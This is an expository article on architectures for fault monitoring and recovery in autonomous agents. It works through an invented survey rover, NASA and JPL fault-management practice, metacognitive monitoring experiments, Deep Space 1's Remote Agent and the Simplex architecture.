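# Architectures for monitoring and fault recovery in autonomous goal-directed agents

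## What monitoring and recovery do in an agent that plans

An autonomous goal-directed agent is a machine or program that is given a goal and works out the steps itself. Space probes, field robots and software agents built on language models are examples. Such an agent can fail in more ways than a machine that repeats a fixed routine. A sensor can drift or a motor can stall, as in any machine, but the planning software can also start from wrong information about the world and produce a plan that is logical but useless. Fault monitoring and recovery is the part of the design that detects these faults and corrects them, or at least keeps them from getting worse. Spacecraft engineers call this fault management or fault protection, and computer scientists call it fault tolerance. A basic design question is whether it should sit in its own layer above the planner or inside every component.

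### The loop, and an invented rover

Most agents that plan run in a loop. Sensors take measurements, and a state estimator combines them into a single estimate of the agent's location and condition. The planner uses the goal and that estimate to produce a sequence or network of actions. The executive carries out the plan step by step and reports how it goes. Actuators (motors, valves, heaters) change something in the world, the sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats.

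A hypothetical survey rover has an executive, a planner, a navigator that estimates position and steers, a power manager that tracks the battery, and an arm that drills and stores samples. In the morning an operator gives it the goal "collect five samples and be back by dusk". Nobody specifies which rocks to sample, in what order, or by what route.

*On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues) describes the three-layer software architecture that builders of complex robots most often choose. The top layer, called the decisional layer, contains the planner. The executive layer below it breaks each planned action into elementary functions, reacts quickly when one of them fails, and passes the problem up to the decisional layer when it has no remedy. The functional layer connects those functions to the sensors and motors and must keep up with the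 hardware in real time. NASA's Deep Space One probe used an architecture of this type in flight in 1999.

This design can handle a fair number of problems without any added mechanism. If a boulder blocks the rover's route, the executive can try another way round, and if that fails, the planner can make a new plan from the rover's current position. Lussier and colleagues call this robustness, meaning correct service despite an uncertain environment. They reserve the term fault tolerance for correct service despite faults in the agent's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a bad sensor or a software bug. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, especially where sensors are involved. The distinction still matters for an agent that plans, because replanning helps only while the planner's model of the world is accurate. If the model contains a wrong value, the new plan will be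 based on the same wrong value.

The planner can also be faulty. Planning problems are often too hard to solve exactly in reasonable time, so designers give up some guarantees of correctness or completeness for speed. Lussier and colleagues include these compromises in what fault tolerance has to cover.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary. A fault is a defect or other cause of the trouble. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the wrong service or behaviour that follows.

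Suppose the rover's battery holds 600 watt-hours when healthy but now holds only 480 because one cell has aged. The aged cell is the fault. The power manager calculates the remaining charge by subtracting what the rover has used from a stored capacity value of 600. By mid-afternoon the rover has collected four samples and used 300 watt-hours, so the power manager estimates that 300 remain, when the battery has only 180. That incorrect estimate is the error. The planner allows 80 watt-hours for the fifth sample and 160 for the drive home, which appears to leave 60 to spare. The rover drills, turns for home and stops with more than a third of the drive left. Being stranded at dusk is the failure. Had the rover turned back after the fourth sample, it would have arrived with about 20 watt-hours to spare.

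A fault does not always lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and they stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. If the order were for two samples, the rover would return every evening with the same wrong figure in its memory, and its operators would never learn of the bad cell. A monitor is any mechanism that compares what is happening with what should be happening and raises an alarm when they differ. It can help after an error has occurred but before the error causes a failure.

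Which of the three labels applies also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which one component's failure becomes a fault for the next component that depends on it. When the rover's battery delivers less than its rating, that is an external fault for the power manager. The power manager then fails by supplying a wrong figure, which is a fault in the planner's input. The planner calculates correctly from that figure, so examining the planner alone would not reveal why the rover stopped. A check at either interface, between the battery and the power manager or between the power manager and the planner, could have caught the problem.

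Some engineers use the words differently. NASA's draft handbook on fault management (2012) defines an error as the difference between the desired state and the estimated state, as control engineers usually do. By that definition the rover has no error in mid-afternoon, because its estimated charge agrees with the plan. A monitor that only compares the estimate with the plan cannot detect that the figure of 300 is wrong.

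### The five jobs

Fault handling consists of five jobs. The definitions below follow the NASA handbook in substance but change one term. The handbook calls locating a fault "isolation", which a newcomer would probably take to mean cutting the fault off.

| Job | Meaning | The rover's aged cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Establish that something unexpected has happened | The voltage sags too far when the drill starts |
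| Locate | Narrow down where the cause lies | The battery, and neither the drill nor the wiring |
| Diagnose | Work out what the cause is | One cell has lost capacity |
| Contain | Keep the trouble from causing further trouble | Withdraw the old charge figure before the planner uses it again |
| Recover | Restore what the agent needs for its goal, or for a reduced goal | Set the capacity to 480 and plan again: four samples, home by dusk |

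Real systems often depart from the logical order in the table. *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of practice from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, limits onboard fault responses to cases where people on the ground cannot practicably respond or where action is needed within two weeks of detection. Outside critical events such as entering orbit, the spacecraft's main task is to reach a safe state, a condition it can hold without further harm, and to stay there, able to receive commands, typically for two weeks. The spacecraft detects and contains the fault, but full recovery waits for people on the ground to find the cause.

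When an agent goes into a safe state, it gives up its current goal, a loss that the engineering term "safing" rather obscures. The NASA handbook defines safing as replacing the system's current objective with a lesser set that preserves its hardware. A rover that parks itself and calls for help, for example, has given up on five samples by dusk. *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* (Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that unnecessary safing in current spacecraft hurts the mission and that the present architecture is "not sustainable as increased autonomy is desired". It proposes moving diagnosis on board. In the paper's simulation, software compares the spacecraft with a model of its hardware, identifies the faulty component, and lets the craft carry on with the parts that still work. This is an early prototype and its developers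 are making the case for it, but it shows why the division of the five jobs between agent and operators is now in question.

### Two places to put the monitors

A separate monitoring layer sits outside the planner and the components it watches, and has its own model of correct behaviour and the authority to intervene. The simplest form is a watchdog timer, which restarts the main computer when its regular "I'm alive" messages stop. A more capable form is the request checker in the robot architecture of LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory. The checker sits between the executive and the functional modules. It compares every request with the robot's current state and a set of rules the developers wrote in advance, and rejects any request that would break a rule. The laboratory has used the architecture on several robots, including a museum guide called Rackham. Other designs also monitor the agent's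 reasoning, from what researchers call a meta-level.

Built-in detection puts the checks, and usually the first response, inside each component as part of its normal work. Avižienis and colleagues describe the "self-checking component", which tests its own results while doing its job. They say its advantage is that it clearly defines the area within which an error should stay. JPL's Mission Data System architecture adopted the broader idea of treating fault handling as part of ordinary control.

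In mid-afternoon, the rover has four samples aboard and the power manager's stored estimate of the remaining charge is 300 watt-hours. With built-in detection, the power manager also measures battery voltage under load. When the drill starts, the voltage falls lower than it should for a battery with that much charge. The power manager lowers its estimate, switches off the arm's heater and sends the planner the new number. The check is fast and begins close to the cause of the fault. But it covers only the battery, not dusk or the five samples, so the rest depends on the planner using the correction properly. And if the programmer who assumed a capacity of 600 watt-hours also used that assumption in the voltage check, the check may well pass despite the error.

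The check can instead be moved from the power manager to a separate layer with one rule: refuse any drive that would leave too little charge to get home. When the executive requests the drive to the fifth rock, the layer adds 80 and 160 and compares the total with the charge available. If it gets the charge from the power manager, it compares 240 with 300 and allows the drive. Separating the layer from the planner has then gained nothing, because both use the same bad information. If the layer has its own voltage reading and its own model of the battery, it compares 240 with something near 180, refuses the request and sends the rover home. It can do this without identifying whether the cause is an aged cell, a stuck heater or a dragging wheel. The layer can therefore catch faults that nobody listed, but it provides no diagnosis to guide repairs.

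Many real systems combine the two arrangements. JPL sorts all its on-board protection into "subsystem internal" and "system" fault protection, and lists Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini as programmes that used this practice. A summary in NASA Tech Briefs (2007) gives the same division twelve years later. Both kinds of protection may respond to a single fault. In the undervoltage response that JPL describes, the power hardware detects that the supply voltage has stayed below a set value for a set time and sheds every non-essential load. It then signals the command subsystem, which starts the recovery.

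On the rover, the same response would trigger during the drive home, when the battery was nearly flat. It might well save the electronics, but it would come much too late for the rover to achieve its goal.

Relying too heavily on component-level protection is a known hazard. After NASA lost the Mars Observer probe, investigators found that most of its fault protection was low-level management of spare units, with little top-down design. The NASA handbook repeats this finding as a lesson for later projects. The investigators also found that nobody had tested the fault-protection software on the actual spacecraft before launch, so we cannot tell from this case how much the component-level design was to blame.

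### The design question

A designer therefore has to decide, for each fault that matters, whether a separate layer, the component itself or both should handle it. The designer can compare these options by how many of the faults they catch, how quickly they act, how far the damage spreads, and what happens when the monitor itself fails.

In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues define coverage relative to a goal. It is the fraction of the component failures that could defeat the goal that monitors can detect even in principle, preferably weighted by likelihood. For example, an undervoltage trip covers the aged cell if the goal is to protect the rover's electronics, but hardly covers it if the goal is to return by dusk. Coverage also depends on what the designers thought could go wrong. JPL's practice does not usually require on-board protection against design errors or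 operator mistakes, although it permits both. That was reasonable for spacecraft that ran stored sequences of commands. It is harder to defend for an agent with a planner, because a wrong model is a design error and may be the most likely fault.

Johnson and colleagues treat fault handling as a chain of five steps: the system must be able to detect the fault, actually detect it, diagnose it, choose the right response and carry out that response. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If each of these probabilities is 95 per cent, the whole chain succeeds about 77 per cent of the time.

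The response has to finish before the goal is lost, and every step in that chain takes time. Engineers compare the response latency (the time from the fault until something has stopped or corrected its effects) with the time to criticality (the time from the fault until the damage becomes unacceptable). The rover's real deadline is when it sets off for the fifth rock, well before dusk and before anything looks wrong from outside.

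*A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) describes limiting the spread of damage with fault containment regions, which are subsystems that keep working correctly whatever goes wrong outside them. It requires these regions to have physical separation, electrical isolation and independent power supplies. Those measures would stop a short circuit in the rover's arm from disabling the navigator, but they wouldn't stop the power manager from sending the planner a false charge figure of 300 over a working connection. An agent that plans therefore also needs to contain false information, which is harder than containing an electrical fault.

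Monitors can also fail. One may miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and moving its threshold to reduce one kind of mistake generally increases the other. Johnson and colleagues count false alarms as a drawback of having a monitor, since the system then responds to a fault that does not exist and may lose data, spare capacity or the whole mission. A rover whose battery check is too sensitive returns with two samples on a day when it could have collected five. Butler considers the most important problem with watchdog timers to be protecting the system from a failure of the watchdog. He also cites the flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter with redundant flight computers, in which most of the problems found came from defects in the logic that managed the redundancy.

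## Listing the faults and deciding where each is caught

The draft NASA handbook contains most of a method for deciding where to handle each fault, spread across different chapters. The designer works out what the agent must not lose, lists the faults that could cause that loss, and estimates how quickly each one does damage. The designer then assigns each fault to a part of the system that can detect it and act in time. The handbook gives no guidance on which architecture is better in general, because the architectures section of the 2012 draft is still a placeholder.

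### What the agent must not lose

Engineers usually start with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list how each component can fail and trace the consequences. NASA expects projects to do this, but warns that a design based only on such an analysis will often be complicated, incomplete and fragmented. It recommends working down from the mission as well, by asking which goals matter, which resources and limits need protection, and which functions must keep running whatever happens.

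The rover's goals are to collect the five samples and return by dusk. Its resources are the battery charge and the samples already on board. The radio and enough heating to keep the electronics working have to stay on, because without them the rover cannot wait in a safe state for its operators.

Where a fault should be handled also depends on whether the agent can try the task again. NASA contrasts a comet flyby, which collects all its data in one short encounter, with a survey that has to cover 95 per cent of the Earth's surface five times. If the main computer restarts during the flyby, the probe must recover by itself within the encounter. After the same fault, the survey satellite can stop, protect itself and wait for people on the ground to fix the problem. The rover can leave a failed drilling attempt until the next day, but it has to drive home the same day.

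### Making the list

Developers' fault lists tend to be weakest on software. Fitz and Whitman (2016), in *Technical Reference Suite Addressing Challenges of Providing Assurance for Fault Management*, say that developers' own analysis of software faults is almost always incomplete. They worked with NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program, whose analysts check critical software separately from the people who write it. The programme began a shared database of adverse conditions so that analysts could look beyond the faults a project had already identified. By December 2016 it held data from fifteen projects, according to Fitz (2016), in *Assurance of Fault Management Risk-Significant Adverse Condition Awareness*. Such a database can remind a team of faults that other teams have met, but it doesn't include faults that nobody has recorded.

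A list of faults made from components will also miss most of the ways a planner goes wrong. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory that built the request checker, divide the faults of decision-making software into internal faults and interaction faults. An internal fault lies either in the knowledge the software reasons from, such as facts and models, or in the inference procedure that turns this knowledge into decisions. An interaction fault arises where the software exchanges information with people or other components.

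The rover could have any of these faults. Its stored battery capacity of 600 watt-hours becomes wrong once a cell has aged, which is a knowledge fault. A search routine that drops the dusk deadline when it runs short of computing time has an inference fault. If the operators write times on one clock while the planner reads them on another, the plan will be an hour off even if both are working correctly.

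These distinctions are useful because they tell the designer what a check needs. To catch faulty inference, a check can use the planner's own facts and simply test whether the finished plan satisfies them. Catching a knowledge fault, such as the wrong battery capacity, takes a separate measurement. For the clock problem, the check needs the time of dusk from somewhere other than the message that the planner misread. (A fault in the goal itself, such as a request for the wrong kind of rock, escapes all these checks, because they take the goal as given.)

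One monitor can catch several of the faults on the list. NASA advises projects to reduce the many possible faults to a smaller set of symptoms that the system has to handle. A short circuit in the rover's drill motor, its arm heater or the cable between them will show up as too much current on the arm's supply, and opening one switch stops all three. The power manager can do this without identifying which part shorted, and operators can find that out afterwards.

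NASA's handbook lists dismissing faults because they seem unlikely as a pitfall. It says that items with a low estimated probability are often the ones that fail in flight, and that engineers frequently underestimate both the probabilities and the uncertainty around them. It gives the example of the Constellation programme, whose projects were using the estimated probability of losing the crew or the mission to help choose which faults to monitor. This advice is in tension with the coverage measure of Johnson and colleagues, which preferably weights each fault by its likelihood, and with another part of the handbook, which tells cheaper missions to weigh likelihood against impact when they decide where to use limited resources. A reasonable compromise is to keep faults on the list however unlikely they seem, and to use likelihood to decide how much effort each one gets. That seems especially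 wise for planner faults, for which there is little failure-rate data.

NASA wants a "safety net" under every critical active function to catch faults missing from the list. One such net is the rover's rule against driving without enough charge to get home. The handbook allows a project to leave many complicated low-level faults to the net if it can show that the net is adequate and fast enough. According to the handbook, nets have limits and can "get confused" when several faults occur together or one triggers another.

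### How long before the damage is done

NASA ends the time to criticality at the first effect that irrevocably compromises an objective. Nobody may see the loss until much later, so it is easy to place the end point too late. In NASA's example, a planetary probe leaks propellant on its way to the planet. The probe may not need the lost propellant for months or years, until it has to manoeuvre in orbit, but the time to criticality ends when the tank no longer holds enough for the mission, which could be as early as the following week. The rover's departure for the fifth rock is a deadline of the same kind.

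Time to criticality is often a range, because one fault can have several effects that spread at different speeds. When a fault threatens several objectives, NASA uses the effect that arrives soonest. It also warns that the most severe version of a fault may not be the worst case. For example, a small propellant leak can go unnoticed until too much propellant has been lost, whereas a large one is easy to detect.

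The list should also have separate lines for dead and partial shorts in the rover's wiring, because a dead short needs a fast monitor and a partial short needs a sensitive one. A dead short on the arm's supply draws a huge current that exceeds any sensible limit. A partial short that draws only a little more than a working drill could stay under the limit all morning and leave the battery too low for the drive home.

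### How long each level takes

Suppose the dead short becomes critical after 90 seconds, when the overheated cable damages the rover's main power line. The designer now needs the response latency of every part of the system that might deal with it. NASA breaks this into five parts:

- Observation latency lasts from the fault until its effects become observable.
- Detection latency lasts from then until a monitor detects them.
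- Decision latency covers diagnosing the fault, choosing a response and starting it.
- Response execution time is the time the response takes to run.
- Recovery time lasts from the end of the response until the effects have gone and the system is back to normal.

For the short circuit, the first four parts decide whether the rover saves its power line. The figures below are invented, like the rover.

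| Who responds | Observation | Detection | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power manager | 1 s | 2 s | 1 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Separate monitoring layer | 1 s | 10 s | 30 s | 5 s | 46 s |
| Operators on the ground | | | | | 40 min |

The power manager reads the current directly, compares it with a limit and opens a switch. The monitoring layer receives power data less often, needs time to work out what the readings mean for the whole rover, and has to send its command through the executive. If the fault is handled from the ground, the data may have to wait for the next radio contact, and people then have to read the data, agree on a response, write the commands and get them approved.

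With 90 seconds available, the power manager or the monitoring layer can save the power line, but the operators can't. If the short became critical after 30 seconds, only the power manager would be fast enough. NASA describes this as a race between the response and the fault's spreading effects, and asks designers to assess it for every fault management mechanism, including those that rely on people.

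Recovery has a different deadline. Once the switch is open, the power line is safe, but the arm has no power and the rover can't drill. NASA treats a case like this as two response latencies. The automatic response has to finish in time to protect the hardware, and the operators have to restore the lost function in time to meet the goal. If they need 40 minutes to get the arm working on a spare circuit, the rover may still collect its fifth sample, depending on the time of day. It is therefore reasonable to have the power manager contain the fault and the operators on the ground handle recovery.

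The totals also show whether there is time for a backup. The monitoring layer could wait for the power manager and act only if it fails. In the worst case the two attempts take 7 + 46 = 53 seconds, which is within the 90 available. With only 30 seconds available, the layer would be too slow even as a backup, and the designer would need a second fast device, such as a fuse.

Designers can also use spare time to reduce false alarms. Many monitors use a persistence counter, which raises an alarm only after several bad readings in a row, so that one corrupted reading does not trigger a response. The counter adds detection latency. NASA suggests asking what would happen if each such setting were doubled, tripled, halved or cut to a tenth. Tripling the power manager's detection time from 2 seconds to 6 raises its total from 7 seconds to 11. That is harmless in either version of the example, so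 the designer can use the longer count.

### A fault that no component can see

A fast monitor is useless if it cannot detect the fault. Suppose dusk falls at 18:00, but the planner uses a deadline of 19:00 because of the clock mix-up. At 08:00 it produces a plan in which the rover reaches the fifth rock at 16:15, drills for 45 minutes, leaves at 17:00 and gets home at 18:40. Measured against the planner's deadline, this leaves 20 minutes to spare.

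All day, the navigator holds its course, the battery has enough charge for the route, the arm drills normally, and the executive's checks show every step finishing on schedule. No component's check raises an alarm, because each step is sound and the fault lies only in their combined duration. Catching it requires a check that adds up the durations across the whole plan and compares the arrival time with a figure for dusk that did not come through the planner.

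That check can be slow. The drive home from the fifth rock takes 100 minutes, so the rover can leave as late as 16:20 and still be back at 18:00. The time to criticality from 08:00 is therefore 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is long enough for even the operators to review the plan.

But a planning agent also replans. If the rover meets a boulder at 15:30 and makes a new plan with the same wrong deadline, only 50 minutes remain, which is barely enough for the 40 minutes the operators need. At 16:00 only 20 minutes would remain, and the operators would be too slow. The check therefore belongs on board and has to run on every new plan before the executive starts it.

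A few lines of the rover's finished list might look like this:

| Fault | Time to criticality | Who can see it in time | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead short in the arm | 90 s | Power manager, monitoring layer | Power manager, with the monitoring layer as backup |
| Aged battery cell | Hours | Power manager, or a layer with its own battery reading | Power manager for the measurement, monitoring layer for the decision to drive |
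| Plan that ends after dusk | 20 min to 8 h | A check on the whole plan | Monitoring layer |
| Worn drill bit | Weeks | Operators, from drilling times | Ground |

The last row follows a common kind of requirement. NASA's example makes the ground responsible for every fault whose time to criticality exceeds a fixed value. In JPL's practice, the corresponding figure was about two weeks. For a rover with regular radio contact, it could be a day or less, but it has to be comfortably longer than the slowest ground response, allowing for a missed contact.

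### What eight NASA projects did

Savarino, Fitz and colleagues (2015), in *Fault Management Architectures and the Challenges of Providing Software Assurance*, surveyed eight NASA projects to find out where real designs put their fault handling. Three were Earth-orbiting missions, three were classed as deep-space missions, including the Curiosity rover's mission and the James Webb Space Telescope, and two were for human spaceflight, the International Space Station and a test flight of the Orion capsule. Independent analysts assigned to each project, rather than its developers, answered 35 questions on architecture and nine on the methods used to check it.

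Fitz and Whitman's follow-up paper reports the findings and sorts the designs into centralised and hybrid. In a centralised design, one top-level program handles all the fault management done in software. A hybrid design also has a top-level program, but its subsystems detect and respond to their own faults too. This distinction is similar to the one between a separate layer and built-in detection, but not identical, because a central program need not have its own model of correct behaviour. Even the most centralised designs had some hardware protection, such as circuit breakers. Fitz and Whitman also say that no flight software is fully distributed, because something at the top can always command everything else.

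Earth orbiters tended to be more centralised and vehicles for human crews more distributed. Deep-space missions fell anywhere on the scale, depending on the mission and the developer. (Elsewhere in the paper Fitz and Whitman say that deep-space missions usually favour hybrid designs, so the result for that group is a loose one.)

They describe the choice as a trade-off between the simplicity of a centralised design and the robustness of a tiered one. A central program usually keeps its limits and responses in tables, so engineers can change them without rebuilding the software and reviewers can find them in one place. The rules inside subsystems are more often written into the code, with the documentation spread over many files.

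Hybrid designs also risk having a subsystem and the top-level program respond to the same fault at once. If the rover's power manager cuts power to the arm while the monitoring layer is folding it away, the arm stops half folded. An agreed waiting time, like the one in the 53-second backup, is one way to prevent this.

Fitz and Whitman also report that the lower the level that can handle a fault, the less the fault affects the system. They offer this as an observation and give no measurements to support it. If it is taken as advice to handle every fault at the lowest level able to do so, that level must be able to detect the fault as well as stop it in time. The advice is sensible for the short circuit, because the power manager's response disables the rover's arm for a while, whereas a later response might lose the rover the day. For the plan that ends after dusk, the lowest level that qualifies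 is the monitoring layer.

The survey cannot show which arrangement works better. None of its 35 architecture questions covers how many faults a design caught in flight, how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm. Several of the projects, including the Webb telescope, had not yet flown. "Robustness" in the findings is therefore the analysts' judgement of the designs.

Flight records alone would not settle the matter, because demanding missions tend to get hybrid designs. If hybrids failed more often, the difficulty of the missions might be the reason. Habit also affects which architecture a mission gets. One developer of a complex deep-space project had built an Earth satellite with a scaled-down version of much the same hybrid architecture. Another was basing a deep-space project on the simple centralised design of an earlier Earth orbiter, although the new mission needed more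 autonomy. Fitz and Whitman conclude that in some cases the developer shaped the architecture more than the mission did, but they accept that their sample is too small to be statistically significant.

All eight projects used fixed rules, in which a monitor watches for a set condition and triggers a set response, and this creates a further difficulty for an agent that plans. None used the newer approaches, in which the software works from a model of the system or from its goals. A system of fixed rules does not monitor for a fault that nobody foresaw, and it reacts only if the fault's effects trip some other rule. In the dusk example they never do, because every reading stays normal until the light goes.

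## Building a separate monitoring layer

The rover's fault list requires the monitoring layer to reject any plan that ends after dusk and any drive that needs more charge than the battery has. Both decisions depend on facts from several components, and the layer must be able to get those facts and act on them. Anderson and Oates (2007), in *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning*, say that component X monitors and controls component Y when information about Y's state flows to X and control information flows from X to Y. Researchers have put such a layer over an agent's reasoning, its physical motion and its calls to other software, and the layer's placement largely determines which faults it can catch.

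### Watching the agent's reasoning

A planner can waste time without issuing a wrong command. Suppose a rover's planner spends a whole morning comparing two routes that differ by a few metres. All the sensor readings are normal, and the executive reports no failed step because it has no step to carry out. A monitor can identify the problem only if it can observe the planner's reasoning.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, proposed an architecture that includes such a monitor. *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996) starts from a reactive subsystem, which responds as soon as a triggering condition holds. It is fast but cannot compare possible actions before performing one. A deliberative subsystem adds that ability. Sloman's later design, H-CogAff, has a third layer for "meta-management", which evaluates the deliberative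 layer and interrupts it if, for example, it is making no progress.

*Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) presents a simplified version of H-CogAff that shows what the top layer needs. An object level senses, reasons about and acts on the outside world, and a meta-level does the same to the object level. The meta-level's internal sensors read a log of the object level's activity, and its internal effectors can change priorities, modify components or start new learning. The meta-level also needs a model of normal reasoning, which it learns by observing the object level. It raises an alarm if the reasoning takes an unusual course while outside events look normal, as with the dithering planner, or if the object level's model of the world predicts something that does not happen.

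Michael Cox and Anita Raja diagrammed the general scheme in 2007, and Kennedy treats her design as an instance of it. The object level perceives the world, which they call the "ground level", and selects actions there, while the meta-level monitors and controls the object level. The scheme is useful for deciding where to place a monitor, but it doesn't specify what the monitor should look for or indicate how well it will work. Sloman calls his layers speculation, prompted by facts about human abilities, by evolution and by the limits of the AI systems of the time.

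### The metacognitive loop

Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis of the University of Maryland made a more specific proposal, and their group measured its effects. Their paper *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005) describes a "metacognitive loop" with three steps: note, assess and guide. An oversight module runs the loop and can trigger retraining in other modules, but does not itself learn.

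To note a problem, the agent needs expectations about its actions and its general performance. When an expectation falls due, the agent adds it to its beliefs, and any observation that contradicts it counts as an anomaly. For example, suppose someone is waiting in a restaurant for a friend who should arrive at noon. Shortly after noon, the belief "I see my friend" contradicts the observation that the friend is not there.

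To assess the anomaly, the module looks it up in a list of known types, each with its own possible repairs. For a missed appointment, the first repair to try is a telephone call. If no type matches, the module falls back on general measures such as asking for help, using trial and error, or giving up and doing something else. Guiding means carrying out the chosen repair, or starting the process that will do so, and checking whether it works.

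A monitor that checks expectations can detect faults that nobody listed in advance, unlike one that relies on fixed fault rules. Anderson and Perlis give the case of a satellite whose operators commanded it to turn away from Earth to look at an object but forgot the command to turn back. Its antenna then pointed the wrong way, so it could no longer receive the missing command. A general expectation of frequent contact with Earth would have failed soon afterwards, and the satellite might have turned back by itself.

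An oversight module can also get stuck while making repairs. Anderson and Perlis therefore want it to be simple and fast, and they treat a long period without progress as an anomaly. The module must then drop the goal, postpone it or get help.

In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) tested the idea on a program that used Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards how valuable each action is in each situation. The program moved around an eight-by-eight grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, it had a good policy, or rule for choosing its next move. The experimenters then changed the rewards abruptly. In the harshest case, the corners worth 10 and minus 10 points swapped values. They tried 22 such changes, ran each one 20 times, and measured the reward per move over the next 10,000 moves as a fraction of the theoretical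 best.

| What the loop monitors | What it does after three anomalies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard Q-learning) | Nothing | 0.530 |
| Unexpected rewards | Discards the policy and starts again | 0.545 |
| Rewards, time between rewards, average reward | Discards the policy and starts again | 0.546 |
| The same three signals | Makes many more random moves for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
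| The same three signals | Does so, but tapers off over 2,000 moves | 0.526 |
| The same three signals, graded by seriousness | Starts again if the total is serious, otherwise explores more for a while | 0.567 |

The best version improved on the standard learner by about 7 per cent on average. Even the simplest loop helped a good deal after large changes, but after small ones it did slightly worse than no monitoring because it discarded a policy that was still good. Adding more signals made the loop react sooner but also made it respond too readily, and in some runs it went through three or four policies. The best version ignored some repeated alarms within 50 moves and waited at least 2,000 moves after each response before responding again.

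Anderson and colleagues express the trade-off as an inequality. Monitoring improves performance if D × V > F × I, where D is the number of real problems detected, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms and I is the average loss from an unnecessary response. The computing time that the monitor uses is counted separately. For the rover, discarding a plan wastes some computing time, whereas parking until the operators call back loses most of a day, so parking requires far stronger evidence.

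The experiment also showed that a monitor with its own code and model can still depend on the component it monitors for evidence, a weakness that better thresholds cannot remove. When the corner worth minus 10 became worth plus 10, the learner rarely encountered the change because its policy was to avoid that corner. The loop got all its evidence from the learner's experience, so it underestimated the change, and the most careful version sometimes did worse than a cruder one.

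A grid of 64 squares is also a very small test, and the standard learner would have adapted in time anyway. Anderson and colleagues expect monitoring to matter more for agents with fixed policies, which do not adapt without it, but they did not test one in this experiment. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) applies the idea to training itself. It proposes a monitor that checks whether learning is stable, restricts it when it is not, and gradually restores trust.

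### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let a planning agent called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe in flight. Alongside its planner and executive, Remote Agent had a dedicated diagnosis module, Livingstone, which held a model of the normal and failed modes of each spacecraft component. Livingstone used the executive's commands to predict the sensor readings. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of failures that would explain them all and reported the result to the executive. The executive could then ask for a repair. If no repair worked, the planner made a new plan that did without the lost equipment.

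Engineers tested this by feeding the software false readings that simulated faults. When a camera appeared to be stuck on, Remote Agent tried to switch it off and then planned around it. When an electronics unit stopped responding, it revived the unit by resetting it. When a small thruster appeared to be stuck shut, it changed to a control mode that did not need that thruster. It also recognised that one sensor was giving a false reading and ignored it. A model that covers the whole craft helps here, because a faulty switch and a faulty sensor on a healthy switch can produce the same reading, and telling them apart takes evidence from elsewhere.

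The first run ended early because of a problem unrelated to the simulated faults. On the second day, the ion engine kept thrusting past its planned stop time. Two parts of the executive's program, running concurrently, were each waiting for the other, a condition called deadlock. The ground team saw that the agent had stopped making progress, ended the run, and within hours traced the problem to a missing lock in the executive's code. The timing that triggered the deadlock had never occurred in ground tests. A shorter run on 21 May completed the experiment's remaining objectives.

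Livingstone did not help with the deadlock because its model described the spacecraft's hardware but not the executive. A better model would not have been enough, since Livingstone relied on the executive to act on its reports. A timer outside the executive, though much cruder than Livingstone, could have caught the problem by raising an alarm if the engine was still running some minutes after its planned stop. The experiment was a success for model-based diagnosis, although it lasted only days and its device failures were simulated. It also showed that the software that carries out the plan should itself be monitored.

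### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture needs much less than Livingstone, which required a model of every component it might have to diagnose as faulty. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described Simplex in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Simplex pairs a complex controller, which performs better but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. Decision logic lets the complex controller run while the system stays in its "recovery region", the set of states from which the simple controller could still keep it safe. The logic switches to the simple controller before the system can leave that region.

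Sha's real-world example was the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new control software for normal flight and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

The decision logic responds to a fault in the complex controller only if the fault pushes the system towards the edge of the region, so it does not have to identify whether the cause is a programming bug, a badly trained neural network or corrupted memory. This suits an agent with a planner, because planning mistakes are hard to list in advance.

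Suppose the rover's navigator is the untrusted controller and is driving at 2 m/s towards a boulder. The trusted controller can only brake at 1 m/s² until the rover stops. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres, so the layer must start braking at least 2 metres from the boulder.

But the layer checks the distance only every half second, and between checks the navigator may do the worst thing within its power, which is to accelerate at 0.5 m/s². In half a second the rover would then travel

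2 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² = 1.06 m

and reach a speed of 2.25 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 2.25² ÷ 2 = 2.53 m. The two distances add up to 3.59 m, so the layer has to switch to the brake if a check finds the boulder within about 3.6 metres.

For any speed v, maximum acceleration a, braking rate b and time T between checks, the switching distance is

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² ÷ 2b.

If the layer checks every 0.1 seconds, the result is 0.20 + 2.10 = 2.30 m. Checking five times as often lets the navigator get 1.3 metres closer to the boulder at the same speed. A layer that checked every half second but used the simple figure of 2 metres could let the rover continue when the boulder was 2.01 metres away. By the next check the boulder might be only 0.95 metres away, and the rover would hit it at about 1.8 m/s despite full braking.

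The region depends on speed as well as distance. At 0.2 m/s with half-second checks, the switching distance is only 26 centimetres, so the rover can still creep up to a rock and drill it. The earlier rule about charge has the same form, but uses the energy needed to drive home instead of the braking distance.

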